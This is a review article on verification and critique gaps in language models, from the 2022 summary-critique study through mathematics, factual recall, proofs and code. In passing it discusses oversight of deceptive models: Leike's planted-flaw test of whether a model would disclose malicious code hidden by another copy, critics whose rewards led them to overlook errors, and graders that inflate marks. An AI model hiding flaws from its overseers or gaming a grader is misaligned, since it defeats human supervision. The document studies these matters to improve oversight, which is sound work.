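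A simple case shows the size of this advantage. Suppose one of the two answers is right and the other is wrong. The program rejects every criticism of the right answer, so false alarms don't affect the choice. Suppose also that the critic finds the real flaw in the wrong answer half the time. It then picks the right answer in those cases, and in the rest, where neither answer has a valid critique against it, it picks by coin toss. The critic therefore picks the right answer 75% of the time, despite missing half of the flaws. A discriminator that gives yes/no verdicts would have to accept right answers 50 percentage points more often than wrong ones to do as well, for example 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones.

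Lucky guesses help the critic too. Saunders and colleagues' example for RACE has two questions with four options each. If one answer is wrong, a critic that chooses a question at random and then proposes a different option at random will be right one time in six. It will pick the better set of answers about 58% of the time without reading the passage, compared with 50% for a discriminator that guesses at random.

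Luck explains much less on addition. If a seven-digit sum has one wrong digit, a random guess at its position and correct value has only a 1 in 63 chance of being right, so the protection from false alarms probably matters more there. On 3-SAT the critic had the same protection and still did worse than the discriminator. This may be because the critic had to name a specific failed condition, while the discriminator needed only a rough indication that something was wrong.

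Saunders and colleagues expected the advantage to shrink as models improve, because learning which critiques a person will accept is much easier than finding flaws. They also considered the advantage a real benefit of keeping a person involved.

### Changing how much help the critic gets

On summaries, Saunders and colleagues tried several versions of C with more or less human help:

- No human help: the model rates how helpful its own critique is, and that score decides which summary wins.
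- A better critique: the model writes eight critiques, and a person checks only the one that the model rates most helpful.
- More checking: a person checks all eight critiques and judges the summary by the most severe valid one.

Removing the person made little clear difference. Showing the person the best of eight critiques worked better than showing one ordinary critique, and showing all eight worked better still, but even that seemed to do worse than the discriminator. The positive gap on summaries therefore wasn't just a result of giving the critic too few attempts.

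The version without human help would be most informative on the synthetic tasks, where the gap was negative. Saunders and colleagues predicted that C would fall below D on addition, alphabetising and RACE if the model had to judge its own critiques. Their explanation of the negative gaps is plausible and fits the arithmetic above, but they didn't run this test of it.

Saunders and colleagues also varied the number of summaries to choose from. Selecting by critique gave better summaries from four candidates than from two, but possibly worse ones from eight than from four. The results were noisy, though a decline would make sense, because a larger set is more likely to include a summary with a serious flaw that the critic fails to point out, and that summary is then chosen. They took the results as a sign that their critics weren't robust enough to serve as discriminators.

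### What labelers miss without help

The summary results depend on labelers being able to recognise a good summary, and another part of the study gives reason to doubt that they can. Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, alone or with the help of eight model-written critiques. The passages were longer than those used in training. Labelers with critiques found about 50% more flaws without spending appreciably longer on each summary.

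When labelers worked alone, they found something to criticise in 54% of the model-written summaries, and their average rating was 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found something to criticise in 78%, and their average rating fell to 4.9.

Some of the additional criticisms were trivial, and labelers might have accepted false ones because a model suggested them. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw. One passage described Israeli soldiers coming to take a girl's father in the winter of 1990, and the misleading summary said they took her mother. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra criticisms were not noticeably worse.

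A former member of the OpenAI team, writing on the Alignment Forum, considered this the cleanest test in the study and called the overall results a promising sign, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach would work for alignment in practice. In a more direct experiment, labelers chose the better of two summaries. Critiques written by people made their choices measurably more accurate, as judged by the consensus of five other people, but critiques written by models produced an improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

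The labelers missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws when they worked alone, and more than half with help. Ordinary flaws may be easier to find, but the result makes unassisted ratings a doubtful reference standard. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, later found a similar problem in ChatGPT's training data. They ran a critic on answers that a labeler had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second labeler gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

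Flaws that labelers miss could inflate the CD gap. Suppose a critique exposes a real error that most labelers overlook, and the person checking the critique agrees with it. The critic then picks the other summary. If the people who rate the summaries haven't seen the critique, they may prefer the one with the error, and the critic's correct choice is scored as wrong. The discriminator learned from labelers who overlook the same error, so it is more likely to pick the summary the raters prefer. Saunders and colleagues warn that their measures are especially unreliable if labelers systematically miss flaws. Missed flaws could account for part of the positive gap on summaries, but the data don't show how much.

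### What the contrast can show

Having a checker doesn't determine whether the CD gap is positive or negative. All four synthetic tasks had a perfect checker, yet the gap was positive on one and negative on the others. The 3-SAT result contradicts the idea that models explain flaws well where a checker exists and badly where it doesn't.

Whether it has some weaker influence is harder to say, because the two groups of tasks differed in many ways at once:

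| | Summaries | Synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores the answers | Labelers | A program |
| Who checks the critiques | Labelers, who also grade severity | A program, as valid or invalid |
| Source of training critiques | People | A program |
| Training data across models | The same for all five | Partly based on each model's own answers |
| Possible flaws | Open-ended | A few fixed kinds |
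| Difficulty | Easy for people to evaluate | Adjusted to suit the models |
| Incidental cues | Labelers' writing styles | No labelers to recognise |

The cues in the last row could raise D even if the discriminator doesn't understand the summary. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might detect which labeler wrote an answer and predict a flaw because that labeler seems prone to mistakes. The models learned to write by imitating labelers, so their summaries might carry similar traces. A discriminator could use these traces, but a critic couldn't turn them into a criticism that a person would accept.

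Another of their experiments limits how much this can explain. They tested whether the model could pick the honest summary from a pair in which the other was deliberately misleading. The same labeler had written both, so recognising careless labelers couldn't help. The discriminator still did better than the model's ratings of its own critiques, no matter how many critiques it wrote. Deliberately misleading summaries might have other giveaways, though, and the model may have rated nitpicks above serious flaws.

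RACE is the closest match to the summaries, because both tasks involve reading a passage. Critiques did better than verdicts on RACE and worse on summaries. But a RACE critic chooses from a short list of options, while a summary critic has to find the flaw and describe it, so the study can't separate the effect of having an answer key from the effect of having so few possible critiques. It also included only one judged task, so it can't distinguish a peculiarity of summaries from a property of judged domains.

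Two further experiments could separate the effects of some of these differences. Researchers could make the program's verdicts as unreliable as those of the labelers, who agreed with each other about 75% of the time when comparing answers, and see whether the gaps on the synthetic tasks stayed negative. They could also measure the CD gap on summaries with planted flaws, which are known to be there whether or not a labeler notices them.

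Jan Leike, one of the study's authors, described a version of the planted-flaw method in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Someone adds a subtle flaw to an answer, and researchers train a discriminator to tell the altered answer from the original. They then ask the model for a critique and measure how often it mentions the flaw. They need to know only that the change made the answer worse, not whether the original was perfect. Leike thought a small gap between detection and critique would be somewhat reassuring, because if one copy of a model hid malicious code in a program, another copy would presumably recognise it and mention it when asked for a critique.

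The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the discriminator might learn only what looks like a flaw to people. Leike agreed that "ground truth" was too strong a term, but argued that people can check the reason an altered answer is worse much more easily than they can find the flaw. The two scores also need a correction for guessing. A model guessing at random will identify the altered answer half the time but almost never mention the flaw in a critique, so subtracting one score from the other would show a gap of nearly 50 points even if the model had no hidden knowledge.

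### The study's limits and later models

Saunders and colleagues list several limits of their study. Evaluating a summary took people up to about ten minutes, so assistance had little room to help, and success on such an easy task might not carry over to harder ones. They trained only by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so their critique models were unlikely to produce a criticism that no labeler would have made. They also assumed that a model can put a flaw into words, which may not always be true. On subjective questions, labelers may want different things, and there may be no answer that all of them would accept.

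They also doubted that evaluation can always be broken into easier steps. Judging a plan to solve climate change might require answering complex economic questions, and those answers might depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) added evidence from other models that results depend on the task. Larger versions of Google's PaLM 2 were better at judging their own answers to school mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models of every size judged their answers about as well as random guessing would. The paper's explanation is that the wrong answers came largely from false beliefs, which also misled the models when they judged those answers. Both tasks have known answers, so having checkable answers was not enough to make larger models better judges.

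Training methods have changed too. McAleese and colleagues used larger models from the GPT-4 family and trained their critic by reinforcement learning from human feedback, mostly on code. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that the choice of reward can itself create a gap between the quality of a critic's feedback and the quality of its verdicts. When they trained critics on school mathematics problems and rewarded them according to whether another model reached the right answer after reading the critique, the feedback became more helpful but the verdicts remained poor. Some versions of the reward produced critics that left too many wrong answers alone. A version that gave the most reward for correcting wrong answers produced critics that also led the other model to abandon right ones. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding correct verdicts, then rewarding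 both correct verdicts and useful feedback.

This is roughly the reverse of the 2022 result on summaries, where the models gave better verdicts than critiques. A CD gap can therefore reflect what developers rewarded as well as what the model can detect. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports that training goals also mattered for critics that help models build web pages. Training for accurate verdicts worked better on one benchmark, training for helpful feedback worked better on another, and combining them worked better than either alone.

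Those methods need some way to test the result. For writing without a checker, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a model as the judge. One reward scores the critique alone, another scores whether the revised text is better than the original, and a third is based on both texts and the critique together. The model's judgments thus replace the labelers' as the reference standard, and any flaw the model consistently misses will affect the critic's training.

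The discriminator has also changed. In 2022 the models gave their verdict before writing the critique, so the critique couldn't inform the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a shift towards reward models that write critiques and chains of reasoning, increasingly trained by RLVR. Saunders and colleagues had anticipated that stating flaws might help a model judge an answer. When a judge writes its criticisms before giving a score, D includes some of the ability that C was meant to measure, so the difference between them no longer means what it did in 2022.

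## Mathematics, puzzles and factual questions

An answer key lets researchers measure gaps for dozens of models without relying on human judgments. The gaps vary widely. Filtering answers with a verifier can raise a generator's accuracy by 20 points or not at all, depending on the task, which model wrote the answers and how that model was trained.

### Do larger models have larger gaps?

Song and colleagues tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or reason at length. Their main tests were GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, which has harder competition problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. In one version, the model immediately labelled the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score was the probability it gave to "Correct". In another, it wrote a short justification and then gave a score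 from 1 to 10. The researchers then filtered the answers by these scores.

With the written justification, the relative gap tended to rise with the computation used in pre-training. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that computation, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no clear trend. The table gives results for two model families on GSM8K, where "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The last column is calculated from their figures.

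| Model | Accuracy | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap | Relative gap ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 1.0 | 1.8% | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.4 | 12.2% | 0.25 |

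The last column divides the relative gap by accuracy because, as described earlier, the relative gap rises with accuracy even when the verifier gets no better. If a is the accuracy, and T and F are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the relative gap on one problem is a(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F). When T and F are close, this is roughly a × (T − F)/F. Dividing by a gives a rough estimate of how much more readily the verifier accepts correct answers than wrong ones. It is rough because it assumes the verifier behaves the same way on every problem.

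For Qwen-2, this figure hardly changes between the 1.5B and 72B models, so the rise in the relative gap over that range seems to come from better answers rather than better judging. For Llama-2, it increases more than sevenfold, which suggests that the larger models were better judges.

The method of judging also mattered. The 14B Qwen-1.5 model solved 64% of the GSM8K problems, but filtering by its immediate verdicts lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. When it reasoned briefly before giving a yes/no verdict, filtering raised accuracy by 1.8 points. For the 7B Qwen-1.5 model, filtering by immediate verdicts raised accuracy by 7.4 points.

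The trend was also less reliable in instruction-tuned models, which are the ones people use. It disappeared in two of the three families that Song and colleagues tested, and the third had only three models. They had expected noisier results from instruction-tuned models, so they used base models for the main study.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

When each model judges its own answers, a larger model means both a better generator and a better verifier. Song and colleagues separated the two by pairing every generator with every verifier in a family. These are the absolute gaps, in points, for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K:

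| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

For any given generator, a stronger verifier improves the answers more. The 72B verifier helps less as the generator improves, and the largest model's answers get worse when the smallest model verifies them.

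The decline from 21.6 to 2.3 points is partly a ceiling effect, because the 0.5B generator can improve by up to 74 points and the 72B generator by only 18. But the 72B verifier achieves about 29% of the possible improvement for the 0.5B generator and only 12% for the 72B generator. If it accepted right and wrong answers at fixed rates, that share would rise with the generator's accuracy, so it must be worse at telling the stronger model's right answers from its wrong ones.

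Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured the acceptance rates directly, using 15 models as both generators and verifiers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. To compare the generators' errors fairly, they used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once. In mathematics, a 72B Qwen2.5 verifier rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Most verifiers accepted most correct answers, whichever model wrote them.

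Suppose two generators are both right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers from each. If it rejects 68% of the first generator's wrong answers, 82% of the answers it accepts from that generator are correct, a gain of 22 points. If it rejects only 17% of the second generator's wrong answers, 63% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 3 points. Both generators start at the same accuracy, so the difference can't be explained by one having less room to improve.

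In the individual cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak generators' responses often contained contradictions that the verifier could notice. Strong generators' responses were more likely to contain an early mistake, such as an overlooked case, followed by consistent reasoning to a wrong conclusion.

Verifiers rejected more correct answers on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they caught wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, the verifier's own solution is more likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a correct answer that differs from it. If so, some of what researchers measure as verification is the verifier's ability to generate a solution.

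A better verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which verifiers accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at around 65% as verifiers improved, compared with 50% for guessing. When the generator was strong, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the verifier helped little more than using a 7B model on the easiest and hardest problems.

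Weak and middling generators benefited most from verification. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. This helps anyone who wants good answers from a cheap model. It is less encouraging for supervision, where the generator is the strongest model available and the verifier may be weaker.

### Puzzles, matrices and recall

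Verification should help with Sudoku, since checking a grid takes much less work than completing one. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4×4 grid, each with one solution. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them in a single attempt. Filtering its answers raised accuracy by 17 points, to nearly 26%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from filtering.

Size alone was not enough either. Llama-3.1 70B was right 1.7% of the time and gained 5.5 points, while Llama-3 70B was about as accurate but lost 0.8 points. Song and colleagues suggest that training data contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku grids, so only the strongest models can work out how to check a grid. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it. It would also help explain why smaller models can have a positive gap on word problems, where checking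 is not much easier than solving.

Lu and colleagues covered more tasks, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. The verifier gain was larger on GSM8K, Sudoku, 3-SAT and the high-school competition AIME than on questions that mainly require knowledge, including commonsense questions, university subjects and graduate-level science. Lu and colleagues argue that checking an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it.

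They explain the results on 3-SAT and Sudoku with complexity theory, but their puzzles were too small for growth rates to matter much. The 3-SAT problems had at most eight variables, and so at most 256 settings to try, and the 9×9 Sudokus had only 12 blank cells. A simpler explanation is that checking takes fewer steps than solving even at this size. Checking a proposed setting against eight conditions takes eight quick look-ups, while finding a setting that works may take several failed attempts.

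Matrix multiplication, where gains were smaller, fits the simpler explanation. The random test described earlier is a shortcut for verifying products of large matrices, but Lu and colleagues, who say there is no shortcut, used only 4×4 matrices. Multiplying two of those takes 64 multiplications. One round of the random test takes 48, and a wrong product can still pass half the time, so a verifier might as well redo the calculation.

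A verifier can achieve a high verifier gain merely by telling easy problems from hard ones, so the ranking of tasks calls for caution. AIME contains both fairly easy and very hard problems, which may explain some of its large gain.

### Models that already check their work

Lu and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while older models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained more. This result seems to contradict Song and colleagues.

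The newer models had been trained to reason at length before answering, and they often check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the two older families. This measure is crude, since a model may write "wait" out of habit and the count doesn't show whether the check changed the answer, but the difference between the families is very large.

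A model that checks its work while solving can close the gap before anyone measures it. Suppose a model's first attempts at 100 problems include 40 errors. It rereads its working, then finds and fixes 30 of them, so 90% of its final answers are correct. The ten remaining errors are the ones its check missed. If the model is then asked to judge its final answers and repeats the same check, it will approve all ten. The measured gap is zero, even though checking raised accuracy from 60% to 90%.

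This depends on the model repeating its earlier verdicts, and Song and colleagues have some evidence that models do. When they asked Qwen-1.5 models to judge the same answer 64 times, the larger ones usually gave nearly the same verdict every time. They also trained models on their own answers, keeping only those the models had judged correct, and then repeated the process. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. By then, training had already fitted the model's answers to its judgement, so filtering them by the same judgement again removed little.

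A bias towards familiar reasoning also contributes. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training and found that the trained versions accepted more of their own wrong answers but were more useful as judges of other families' answers. When two different models tended to write similar solutions, one was more likely to accept the other's wrong answers. A second model can catch errors that the first keeps missing, provided it doesn't reason in the same way.

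The claim that the gap grows with capability therefore holds only for the relative gap, in base models that judge their own answers to mathematics problems using the right method. Part of that growth comes from accuracy alone. The absolute gap did not grow consistently in Song and colleagues' data. Verifier gain is also an absolute measure, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to.

A model whose gap has vanished can still be a good judge of other models' answers. Reasoning-trained models were among the least useful judges of their own answers but among the most useful judges of other models' answers. Someone choosing a supervisor would learn more from the share of a particular generator's errors that each candidate catches than from the candidate's own gap.

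### How a factual gap opens and closes

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of them correctly, and filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. In other model families, filtering never raised accuracy by a full point and sometimes lowered it by one or two. Song and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a model that lacks a fact can neither state nor recognise it.

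Davidson and colleagues did find a factual gap by following individual facts through training. They invented 150 facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They trained eight models on the sentences alone. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right cure and to reject a wrong one.

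Verification improved before generation in every model. For a while, a model could often tell the right cure from a wrong one but could almost never name it. With more training, most models became good at both, and the gap closed. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training text, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The gap reappeared when Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models soon lost much of their ability to state the invented facts but remained better at recognising them. Larger models kept more of that ability.

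The result was different when the researchers changed a fact by replacing the cure in all the training sentences with a new one. The models learned to name the new cure, but they confirmed both the new cure and the old one, because the new sentences never said that the old cure was wrong.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They couldn't control what these models had read, so they relied on the fact that people write more about some subjects than others, and more about recent events than old ones. With little coverage, the models could neither state nor recognise the facts. With more coverage, they could recognise facts they couldn't state, and with enough they could do both. The models never fully reached the last stage for lottery numbers. Giving them more time to reason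 didn't close the gap.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people, one of them right, who disagree about a score and each ask the model to confirm their version. The model would accept only the correct score in about 70% of cases and only the false one in about 2%. In the rest, it would accept both or neither.

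These results are compatible with the absence of a gap on Natural Questions, because Davidson and colleagues showed the model a correct answer, while Song and colleagues let it choose only from answers it had produced itself. A model that never produces the right answer can't select it, even if it would easily recognise it.

Suppose GPT 5.4 had an even chance of giving the right score for every basketball game. If its acceptance rates also held for its own answers, filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. If it instead always gave the right score for half the games and never for the other half, accuracy would still be 50%, but filtering would add nothing, because no game would have both right and wrong answers. The 50% figure doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

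The studies also differ in where the wrong answers came from. Davidson and colleagues supplied plausible ones, while Song and colleagues' models had to reject mistakes they had just made. A model that wrongly associates a book with an author will tend both to name that author and to accept the name as correct.

A set of trivia questions also mixes facts that a model recalls reliably, facts that barely appeared in its training data and facts in between. Only those in between can produce a gap. Suppose they make up 10% of the questions, and filtering raises the share of correct answers on them from 10% to 20%. The gap over the whole set is then one percentage point, close to what Song and colleagues would have reported as no gap. Their models also judged answers to these questions immediately, whereas Davidson and colleagues told theirs to reason first. Davidson and colleagues didn't test best-of-N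 selection, which would be the most direct way to measure how much of the factual gap a model can use to improve its own answers.

### Proofs written in ordinary language

A grader can mark a word problem using an answer key that lists only the final number. This doesn't work for a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion. Someone asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes will end with that statement whether or not the argument is sound, so the grader has to read the steps.

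In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had specialists grade, step by step, 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems asked for proofs or other open-ended answers. The specialists spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps and judged 58% of the steps correct. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked support or relied on an earlier wrong step.

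Each of the three generators then judged its own solutions. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps that the specialists judged correct (the solve rate) with the share on which the model agreed with the specialists (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on nearly all problems. They found this encouraging, since a verifier may not need to be as strong as the generator it checks.

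This comparison is easy to pass, however, because a judge that approves every step agrees with the specialists on exactly the steps they judged correct, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. Verification will seem easier than generation for any judge that does slightly better. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the specialists on about 61% of all steps, compared with 58% for approving everything, even though it missed 90% of the wrong steps.

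The effect of filtering whole solutions is more informative. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout, or 21%. They also make it possible to work out what would remain if each verifier threw out every solution in which it marked a step wrong:

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Flawed solutions accepted (of 158) | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
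|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41 | 132 | 24% |

GPT-5's verifier gain is 57 points, far larger than any gap in Song and colleagues' grid. Part of that gain may come from GPT-5 recognising which problems were hard or which solutions came from the weakest generator, since the calculation pools all 200. Even so, a strong model could evidently judge difficult proofs well without an answer key. The weaker verifiers failed because they approved almost everything.

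GPT-5 was better at detecting that a solution was flawed than at locating the error. It marked at least one step wrong in 94% of the flawed solutions, but when Pandit and colleagues asked for the first wrong step, it named the right one in only 63%. The prompts differed, and GPT-5 was somewhat better at finding the first error when it had to judge every step. Still, a person relying on its explanation would often look in the wrong place, even when its overall verdict was right. The 2022 study of summaries found a similar gap between verdicts and critiques.

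Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three generators, and its errors were the easiest to catch, as Zhou and colleagues' results would suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. Some of the missed errors look convincing on a quick reading. In one solution, Gemini proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general. An open-weight verifier accepted the step without mentioning the missing proof.

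The reliability of such graders now matters in practice because developers use them to train models to write proofs. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reports that, on 65 undergraduate questions and answers, well-performing models agreed with human grades at least as closely as two human graders agreed with each other. *QEDBench* (2026) found that AI graders persistently tended to give university-level proofs marks that were too high. Models gave little extra credit to proofs from their own family once the analysis adjusted for human experts' judgments of quality. This result is milder than Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers accept more wrong answers from their own family, perhaps because the tasks and models were different.

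A grader that is equally generous to every answer does less harm in training than it would in an exam. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes a small model trained to write proofs, points out that its training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so adding a point to every grade has no effect. The grader still has to rank the attempts correctly. The paper tested graders in two ways. One test compared their grades with human marks on 438 solutions. The other compared them with marks from Gemini 3 Pro, so it measured agreement with another model.

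A single grade can also be unreliable. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), single grades from a Nemotron model had a correlation of 0.56 with human grades on 90 proofs. Averaging five grades raised this to 0.73, and combining different models raised it above 0.8. Two versions of Gemini also differed consistently, with the older one giving the same work 0.34 more points out of 7. A generator could therefore seem to improve only because the grader had changed.

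Grading an answer repeatedly doesn't always help. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over up to 16 quick judgements from one small model and saw no meaningful improvement, whereas letting the model reason for longer helped a great deal. Voting cancels out random variation in a model's verdicts, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. With several graders, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring every grader to approve a proof made accepted proofs more likely to be correct, while a majority vote let more of the correct proofs through. The best cheap open-weight models did as well as frontier models on pass/fail grading, at 1–10% of the cost.

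All of these tests use somebody's judgement as the reference standard, so proofs in ordinary language are hard to check for the same reason summaries are. The difficulty is smaller for proofs, because mathematicians agree far more about what makes a proof valid than readers do about what makes a summary good. A critic can also usually settle a dispute by pointing to the step that fails.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

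A small program called the kernel can check a proof in Lean without a grader of this kind. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on open problems solved by OpenAI's model Astra, explains that the kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the model. A mathematician still has to judge whether the result matters and, as Gasarch warned, whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

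Mismatches are easy to overlook. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one they intended. A mistake in a definition can also make a theorem empty. If the theorem is about all objects with a certain property, and the definition accidentally makes that property impossible, the theorem is true because no such objects exist. Lean will correctly accept the proof.

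This kind of mismatch became important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI's AI system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five specialists. On 3 November the committee reported that it was checking the definitions and the problem statement against the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the Lean version with the informal account (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

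In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the check had shown the formal theorem OpenAI first offered to be slightly too weak, because it didn't establish that the theory constructed in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Further checking by Lean would not have exposed the weakness, since the original theorem had been correctly proved. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which a proof checker doesn't assess either.

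Formal proof thus leaves people with much less to judge. Readers of a Lean proof can concentrate on the theorem and the definitions it uses, instead of following every step as they must in an ordinary proof. For a school problem, the theorem and definitions may take up a few lines that any mathematician could check in minutes. But for Yang–Mills theory, five specialists had to work out what a proof would need to show before they could say that this one did.

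## Code: what running a program settles and what it leaves to judgement

Code falls between mathematics and prose in how fully it can be checked. Anyone can run a program and compare its output with what they expected, and a computer can repeat the comparison thousands of times without a human judge. But running a program doesn't show whether the next programmer will understand it, whether an attacker could misuse it, or whether it meets the customer's needs. People judge those things by reading the code and discussing it. Because the same program can be both tested and judged, researchers can measure how well test results predict people's judgements.

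### A function that passes its tests and is wrong

One request to ChatGPT, which McAleese and colleagues reproduce, was for a function that opens a file only if the file is inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's function works out the file's full path and checks whether it starts with the characters "/safedir". A programmer might test it like this:

| Path requested | Expected result | Actual result |
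|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | Opens | Opens |
| /etc/passwd | Refuses | Refuses |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | Refuses | Refuses |

The third path uses ".." to point outside the folder, but the function simplifies it to /etc/passwd and rejects it. All three tests pass. However, the function will still open /safedir-private/salaries.txt, which is in a different folder, because that path also starts with "/safedir". It will also follow a link inside /safedir that points somewhere else.

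A critic model trained by McAleese and colleagues identified both problems. Its suggested fix, comparing whole folder names, would stop the first trick, but it would stop the second only if the function also found where the link leads.

One more test would have exposed the first mistake, but someone has to think of that test. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) classes program testing as one-sided evidence, because a failed test shows that a program is wrong but passed tests never confirm that it is right. Compiling a program, however, directly settles whether it compiles, and checking a formal proof directly settles whether the proof is valid.

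A failed test shows that code is wrong only if the test itself is correct. OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects can be too strict when used as benchmarks. Developers wrote each test to check a particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail.

People who judge a program only by running it risk missing faults that their tests don't cover. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) review the practice of describing a program to an AI and judging the result by running it instead of reading it. They document security failures in released applications. They stopped collecting cases once they saw a pattern, so their review shows that these failures happen but not how often.

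### Choosing among programs by running them

Tests can also serve as the verifier in best-of-N selection. A model writes many programs for the same task, a computer runs each one on the tests, and the system keeps one that passes. If the tests are correct, every correct program passes, so the only possible mistake is keeping a wrong program that also passes.

A model that judges programs by reading them can accept wrong ones and reject correct ones, and confident comments or tidy formatting may influence it. But it can also consider readability and inputs that no test covers. The distinction between running code and judging it becomes less clear when a model writes the tests. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents now routinely write tests for their own code. An agent that has misunderstood the task may make the same mistake in both its program and its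 tests.

Incomplete tests limit how much extra samples can help. Suppose 5% of a model's programs for a hard task are correct, every correct program passes the tests, and the system picks at random among the programs that pass. The result then depends on how many wrong programs also pass:

| Programs sampled | At least one is correct | Chosen program is correct, if 10% of wrong ones pass | Chosen program is correct, if 1% of wrong ones pass |
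|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% | 84% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 34% | 84% |

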